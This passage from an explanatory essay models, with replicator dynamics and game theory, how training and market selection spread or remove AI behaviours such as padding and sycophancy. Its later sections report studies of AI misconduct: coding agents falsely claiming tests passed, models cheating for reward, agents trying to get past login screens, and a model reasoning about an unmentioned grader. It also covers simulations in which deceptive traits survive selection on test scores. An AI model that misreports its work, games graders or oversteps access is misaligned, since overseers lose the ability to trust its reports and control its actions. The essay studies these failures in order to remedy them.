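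So far, every behaviour has had its own logit, which training can move independently. In a neural network, all behaviours depend on the same parameters, so changing one changes others. Let Kᵢⱼ measure how far an update that raises behaviour j's logit also raises behaviour i's. The ordinary gradient becomes

dzᵢ/dt = Kᵢ₁p₁A₁ + … + Kᵢₙpₙ Aₙ

A behaviour can therefore spread because a related one earns a high reward, even if it earns a low reward itself.

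Suppose an assistant handles equal numbers of quick questions and long reports, and is equally likely to write briefly or at length on each. On quick questions, brief answers earn 0.2 more reward, which pushes the log-ratio towards brevity at 0.1 per unit of time. On reports, long answers earn 0.6 more, which pushes it towards length at 0.3. If half of each push carries over to the other kind of request, the log-ratio on quick questions moves towards padding at 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. Padding then becomes more common on quick questions until nearly all reports are long and the push from reports has faded.

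Barzdukas and colleagues built models whose behaviours came in bundles. They first trained Google's Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse, though the questions under the two labels were identical. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the training never rewarded refusal, because the model now nearly always answered as Alice.

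In another version, the characters had no names, and one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The one that reasoned in Chinese refused questions labelled A. After training on questions labelled B, the model reasoned in Chinese on 95% of the A questions, up from 40%, and its accuracy on the A questions fell from 55% to 11%.

The team created these bundles deliberately, so the results don't show how tightly behaviours are linked in ordinary models. They do confirm the mechanism that also produces correlated traits in the token market. Testing for domination in training requires comparing whole bundles of behaviour, using only the rewards from situations that occur in training.

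### Behaviours that the model never tries

Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, but training can reinforce only what the model produces. The two-character experiment sampled about 128,000 answers during reinforcement learning. In a sample of that size, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per answer has a 12% chance of appearing at least once. Rare behaviours that do appear may still be lost, because chance differences within small groups of answers act like luck in a small market. Rad and colleagues compare this effect to genetic drift.

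In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether reinforcement learning can nevertheless add abilities to a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The original models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers, and the range of problems that a model could solve often narrowed as training continued. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results.

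The comparison depends on how many attempts one allows. Researchers write *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In an invented case, a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%:

| Average over the two problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 51% |

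The trained model does much better on a single attempt, but it has almost lost the ability to solve the second problem. Selection has shifted probability from one existing behaviour to another.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, a reply from June 2026, defends the opposite conclusion. A *curriculum* is a planned sequence of tasks, typically from easy to hard, and arithmetic suggests why it could help. If a solution needs three independent steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time, the whole solution appears once in a million attempts, so training on the hard problem alone would probably never find anything to reinforce. If the model first trains on easier problems until it gets each step right 50% of the time, the whole solution appears once in eight attempts.

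Both positions are compatible with the mathematics. The claim that training only reweights existing behaviours holds exactly if each behaviour has its own logit and the set of tasks stays the same. It weakens when behaviours share parts, because rewarding one can make another likely enough to appear. The absence of unwanted behaviour in a sample from the original model is therefore limited evidence that none will appear after training, which may separately reward the steps that make up an unwanted strategy.

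### Selection among whole models

Developers also select among complete models and prompts. In *population-based training*, they train several models at once, regularly replace the weakest with copies of the strongest, and vary the copies' settings. Hennes and colleagues say such methods have been critical in scaling up training with many agents. Developers save versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training and choose which to release. Some vary and select prompts, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their arithmetic markets. In *distillation*, one model learns to reproduce another's answers.

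| Process | What gets copied | How a new behaviour can enter | Closest dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | The strongest models | Further training changes the copies | Imitation in batches |
| Choosing a checkpoint | One saved version | It cannot | Best response by one chooser, with error |
| Prompt evolution | Successful prompts | Rewriting produces new text | Imitation with mutation |
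| Distillation | The teacher's answers | The teacher already shows it | Fair copying |

Population-based training selects models by rank. Suppose 10 of 20 models are padded, and each round replaces the four lowest scorers with copies of the four highest. If the scores are exact, the padded models are gone after three rounds, whether they trail the plain ones by 0.2 or by 0.002. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a padded model that trails by 0.2 outscores a given plain one 8% of the time. A padded model that trails by 0.02 does so 44% of the time, so whether it survives is mostly luck.

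The choice of checkpoint can make a temporary lead permanent. In the run with plain, padded and useless answers, the average reward reaches 0.795 by time 100 and stays close to 0.8 until after time 7,400. A developer who stops when the reward levels off will release a model that pads nearly every answer, thousands of time units before plain answers would have taken over. Running several copies from different starting points may help, since Mei and colleagues found that swapping two small probabilities was enough to avoid the delay, but copies of the same base model may all start in the same bad position.

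Distillation selects among behaviours only when the developer filters the teacher's answers before the student trains on them. Without a filter, a student that faithfully reproduces the answers of a teacher that pads 12% of them will also pad 12%. If the filter keeps every plain answer and 80% of padded ones, and each student becomes the next teacher, the ratio of padded to plain answers falls by a fifth per generation, as it did per round under selection in batches. Distillation can also give the student behaviours that it would never have sampled, which Yue and colleagues regard as a genuine expansion of its abilities. The student can acquire unwelcome behaviours in the same way.

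### Self-play and no-regret learning

In *self-play*, models train against copies of themselves or one another, so payoffs change as they learn. Researchers often judge self-play learning methods by whether they have *no regret*, meaning that average regret per round tends to zero or below. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies of two no-regret learners approach equilibrium. The guarantee is much weaker in other games. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2013) shows that players can meet the no-regret condition while using only strictly dominated actions.

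A small example shows how. Two agents each choose one of two message formats, A or B, and write either plainly or with padding. They earn more if their formats match:

| Agent's payoff | Formats match | Formats differ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0 |
| Padded | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Plain A strictly dominates padded A, and plain B strictly dominates padded B. Suppose both agents use padded A in odd rounds and padded B in even rounds, earning 0.8 each per round. An agent that had always used plain A, or always plain B, would have matched its partner in only half the rounds and earned 0.5 on average. Neither agent has any regret, because no single action would have done better. Yet both could have earned 0.2 more in every round by leaving out the padding.

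The test misses this because it only compares what an agent did with repeating one action throughout. The agents gain more from coordinating than they lose by padding, and an agent that repeated one action would give up the coordination. Game theorists call a pattern of play that passes this test a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. A stricter test would check whether the agent could have gained by replacing padded A with plain A only in the rounds where it used padded A. An agent that regularly uses a strictly dominated action fails this stricter test.

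Some no-regret algorithms, including exponential weights, remove dominated actions. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016) prove in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* that a wider class of learning rules based on cumulative payoffs also eliminates dominated strategies. A developer who wants self-play to remove a wasteful habit therefore needs to know the update rule as well as the regret guarantee.

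## Checking a forecast against data and changing the outcome

A forecaster can often tell fairly early whether a behaviour in a real population is dying out, levelling off or taking over. A developer or regulator who dislikes the forecast may be able to change the outcome.

### Reading the log-ratio

Take the logarithm of padded's share divided by plain's and plot it over time. Under the replicator dynamic, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the payoff gap. Other processes bend the line. The last column below follows defective and sound models, in the market where users gradually stop checking:

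| Time | Replicator dynamic | Retraining brings padded back at 0.01 | Buyers try twice to meet someone different | Users stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −0.87 | −0.61 | −0.82 |
| 10 | −2.0 | −1.64 | −0.68 | −1.35 |
| 20 | −4.0 | −2.61 | −0.69 | −1.90 |
| 40 | −8.0 | −2.94 | −0.69 | −2.19 |
| Final share | 0 | 5% | 33% | 9.7% |

The replicator and retraining columns are hard to tell apart early on. In a sample of n assistants, the standard error of the log-ratio is 1/√(nx(1 − x)), where x is padded's share. With 1,000 assistants, the standard error is about 0.07 at time 5, when the columns differ by 0.13. By time 20 the difference has grown to 1.4, and the standard error to about 0.2.

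When the share of padded assistants levels off above zero, the company can narrow down the possible causes by withdrawing half of them. If their share climbs back to its old level, either retraining or skewed attention is holding it there. If the share stays at the reduced level, selection has probably stopped, as it did when nobody checked any more. In the first case, withdrawing every padded assistant separates retraining from skewed attention, because only retraining can recreate padding when there are no padded assistants left to copy.

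A log-ratio that rises and falls repeatedly suggests that the payoffs keep changing. When the benchmark alternated between coding and prose, the log-ratio of the padded coding model to the plain one rose from around −3 to around −0.5 and fell back in every cycle.

A straight line is consistent with the replicator dynamic but doesn't prove it. Once padding is rare, choosers who accept any improvement also produce a nearly straight line, with a slope of −0.2, and choosers who always find the best option produce one with a slope of −1. Doubling the margin would double the first slope and leave the second unchanged, so data from two markets with different margins can be more useful than a longer series from one. In training with the ordinary policy gradient, the line flattens even though padding is disappearing. Padding's share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, so plotting against the logarithm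 of time makes the line straight again.

### Separating selection from other changes

A falling line shows that padding is getting rarer, but selection may not be the reason. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets, accuracy rose even in the control without selection. A developer could run a similar control by retraining some models as usual without selecting among them. If the log-ratio falls by 0.2 a month in the market and by 0.15 in the control, selection contributes only 0.05. If the developer then changed its retraining so that it no longer reduced padding, the fall from 50% to 1% would take 92 months instead of 23.

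Without a control, the Price equation can at least separate changes within products from the effect of users switching between them. Suppose two assistants each have half of the market, and the first pads 40% of its answers while the second pads 20%, for an average of 30%. If both developers halve their rates and nobody switches, the average falls to 15% through correction alone. If neither developer changes anything but the second assistant grows to 90% of the market, the average falls to 22% through competition alone. Separating the two effects requires data on market shares as well as rates of bad behaviour, and developers rarely publish both.

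### Trends across releases in 2025 and 2026

Developers report some measurements in *system cards*, the test reports they release with new models. Outside researchers publish others, and the results for sycophancy conflict.

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) put 38 models through fixed conversations, such as one in which a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and turns contemptuous. The oldest third of the models gave way 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no significant trend since 2024. They told 102 models which way a user was leaning on each of 30 decisions and counted the arguments on either side, and every model favoured the user's leaning on average. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's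 Gemini models rose from 1.43 to 1.83 between versions 2.0 and 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in version 3.0. Anthropic's audit, cited in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), found a small fall from 1.77 for Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

These tests measure different things, and a model can learn to resist bullying while still slanting its advice. Parikh also asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. Adding "right?" to the question made older models somewhat more likely to agree, but the newest ones up to 32 percentage points less likely to. Adding "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45. This looks more like the result of training against one recognisable way of seeking agreement than the disappearance of sycophancy, though Parikh did not test the cause.

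False claims about completed work have become rarer in at least one developer's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, describes an automated classifier that looked for clear contradictions between a model's final report and what the model had done. On training tasks that the models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models, compared with 0.16% to 0.30% for later models and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, the log-ratio fell from −5.1 to −6.3, with most of the fall right after the two oldest models. The later flattening could mean that training keeps bringing the behaviour back, but this is weak evidence because each point is a different model with its own mix of training tasks. Digital Applied (2026) quotes an earlier Anthropic system card that reported a steeper fall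 in dishonest code summaries, from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected a coding agent. Corrections became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them concerned false or premature reports. Corrections of such reports may still have become less frequent per message. For example, if all corrections fell from 10 to 6 per hundred messages while the share concerning false reports rose from 20% to 30%, corrections of false reports would fall from 2.0 to 1.8 per hundred. The rise in share is not significant within code-editor sessions or command-line sessions taken separately. Part of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where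 false reports are more common.

Successful cheating in training fell too. Earlier Claude models earned reward by cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of coding episodes, and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 0.06%. But every model in a related comparison tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. If a failed attempt doesn't reduce the reward, because the model can still solve the task properly, selection does little to remove the attempts. Other behaviour did not improve. When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks behind a login screen but no password, all of them tried to get in every time. Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to, if the harm seemed low.

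A change in the test can look like a change in behaviour. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations in September and published new results for GPT-6 Astra on them. With scores for the same model on both versions, a reader can compare results from before and after the update.

### Correction or competition

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives some direct evidence about competition. They randomly assigned 1,500 people to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none, without telling them which version they had. People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, against an average of 65%. The 1.5-point difference is only marginally significant.

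Selection of that strength would have little effect. If everyone who wanted a different chatbot switched to the other version, the more sycophantic version would settle at about 49% of users. So users' tastes don't seem to be pushing developers to make models more sycophantic than they already are, but they are too weak to eliminate sycophancy.

In the clearest documented cases, developers corrected the behaviour deliberately. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some computer tasks rewarded guessing passwords. An audit then found that about half of its computer-use environments encouraged hacking or made it easy. The company temporarily removed these environments from future training runs and added tasks that discourage hacking. These changes came too late to explain the figures for Mythos 5.1, and the system card does not establish why false reports had already declined. Customers'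 complaints may also have prompted some corrections, in which case competition had its effect through the developer's decisions.

### Four remedies compared

Which remedy works depends on what is keeping the behaviour alive. In the table, doubling the penalty means lowering padded's payoff to 0.6, or doubling the loss when a user finds the defect. The figures are final shares:

| Remedy | Padding that retraining brings back | Padding kept by buyers who try twice | Defect that outlasts its checkers |
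|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 33% | 9.7% |
| Double the penalty | 2.5% | 12.5% | 1.1% |
| Have buyers compare both products before switching | 5% | 0 | 9.7% |
| Halve the rate at which the fault returns | 2.5% | 33% | 9.7% |
| Pay for 5% of users to check at all times | 5% | 33% | 0 |

**Raising the penalty** helps in every column but can also remove useful behaviour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position because the user holds it and how often they do so because a reliable source does. The two rates rise together, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models, so instructions against sycophancy may just make a model stubborn. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

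**Widening shortlists** speeds up elimination if buyers overlook rival brands, by up to four times in the earlier two-brand example. But comparing products takes buyers' time. A longer shortlist can also backfire if buyers don't compare the products on it, or if they accept any improvement while payoffs keep changing.

**Reducing the rate at which undesirable behaviours return** requires auditing the training process, which takes computing power and sometimes means losing useful training tasks. Anthropic had tested its computer tasks against older models that were too weak to find the hacks. It now uses substantially more computing power to look for them.

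**Funding constant checks** is the only remedy here that eliminates the hidden defect. If only 5% of users check, but always do so, defective models earn 0.05 less on average, and their share falls from 50% to 1% in (ln 99)/0.05, or about 92 units of time. If a fifth of the other users also check at first and gradually give up, as before, the fall takes about 50 units. Each check costs 0.1, so the programme costs 0.005 per user per unit of time, a twentieth of the cost of universal checking. The funding has to continue, because the defect would spread without checks if retraining brought it back. If retraining does so at a rate of 0.001, constant checks by 5% of users hold the defective share at about 2%.

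The checks must also resemble ordinary use, or a model could behave well only when it recognises that it is being checked. At the start of its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most long coding episodes, although the prompts had not mentioned one.

### When a test score decides which models get copied

All four remedies depend on somebody recognising the bad behaviour. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a simulated population of models whose evaluators see only a test score. Each model is a collection of traits, which Eicher calls beliefs. Every trait has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models with higher average scores leave more copies, and true value has no direct effect on copying. A trait is deceptive if its score is positive and its true value is negative.

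In the simplest version, the two numbers follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ, and the expected starting share of deceptive traits is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

With no correlation, that is 25%. Selection on test scores raised it to about 35% on average over 50 runs. With perfect correlation, deceptive traits never appeared. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner and had little effect on where it settled.

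Eicher then drew traits from beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10% of traits came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final traits were deceptive. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, since a trait from the neutral cluster also counts as deceptive if its value is slightly negative and its score is positive.

The last set of simulations compared remedies. Evaluators who gradually got better at scoring true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but average test scores fell too. Test questions that changed to target common deceptive traits lowered average true value when used alone. Combining both with mutation, which randomly replaces some traits in each copy, reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without a significant change in test scores.

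Eicher concludes that no single remedy is enough, but did not test the remedies in pairs, so two might have worked as well as three. The simulated traits are also pairs of numbers with no internal structure, so the percentages are not estimates for real models. The simulations do show why a penalty based on a poor test can disappoint. A deceptive trait that scores well is not dominated, however harmful it is.

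### A coding agent that says it ran the tests

Suppose a coding agent finishes a change and reports that the tests passed, although it never ran them. To diagnose this case, we first need its selection payoff. The chooser is a developer, or a grader in training, who sees the report and may or may not look at the command log. Invented payoffs might be:

| Agent's selection payoff | Chooser checks the log | Chooser trusts the report |
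|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests and reports the result | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Skips the tests and says so | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Skips the tests and claims they passed | 0 | 1.0 |

The time spent running the tests lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1, and an agent that admits to skipping them leaves the developer with the work. Admitting to skipping the tests is therefore the strictly dominated behaviour. Falsely claiming to have run them is not dominated, because it earns the most whenever the chooser trusts the report. It beats running the tests as long as choosers check fewer than 10% of reports.

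Selection begins in training, where a grader that reads only the report never checks the work behind it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulator that learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate. After release, firms that compare several agents may choose better, but only on differences they can see. If those selecting agents check 2% of reports and shares follow the replicator dynamic, the ratio of false claims to tested work grows at a rate of 0.08 per unit of time. If false claims start at 4% of reports and tested work makes up the rest, false claims reach half in about 40 units of time.

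We have to measure the behaviour itself to check this forecast, because broader figures can mislead. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 real work reports. But in a separate collection of 339 such claims that agents had admitted to, only 3.8% misstated which actions the agent had taken and 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check. Most overstated what the agent's real work had achieved. For example, one agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed its changes to the wrong place.

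An agent whose code fails may still have reported its work honestly. Under the rules of *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, an agent that saw only passing tests and said so has made an honest error, even if hidden tests later fail. The rules count a report as deceptive only if the log contains evidence that the agent knew of a failure, unfinished work or a missing check. Automatic flags also need checking, because *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tested four coding agents, confirmed 13 of 15 suspected false claims of completion.

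The predicted outcome results from too little checking, so the remedy is to check more reports against the log. Yang and colleagues built an automated detector that catches 87% of false claims and wrongly flags 2.2% of true ones. A typical report contains about six claims, so if the errors are independent, the detector would wrongly flag about 13% of completely honest reports. If developers reject every report it flags, false claims start to decline once the detector checks about 13% of reports, compared with 10% for a perfect detector. At 30% coverage, false claims fall from 4% to 1% in about 11 units. At full coverage, the same fall would take about 2 units, but developers would reject about 13% of honest reports.

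Agents can also learn bad habits from false alarms. In one case the detector flagged an agent for not checking for a file that a successful installation normally creates. An agent that loses reward for such omissions may learn to run pointless checks. A simpler remedy for this fault is to have the software run the tests itself and attach the results, though that wouldn't have helped the developer whose changes went to the wrong place.

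Developers are likely to lose interest in checking as false claims become rare, so someone has to fund a fixed level of checking. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time, which gives some idea of how much work a missed false claim can cause. To confirm that the remedy still works, a developer would need about 2,500 reports from each release, enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with reasonable confidence. The reports should come from runs in which the agent had no sign that anyone would read the log.
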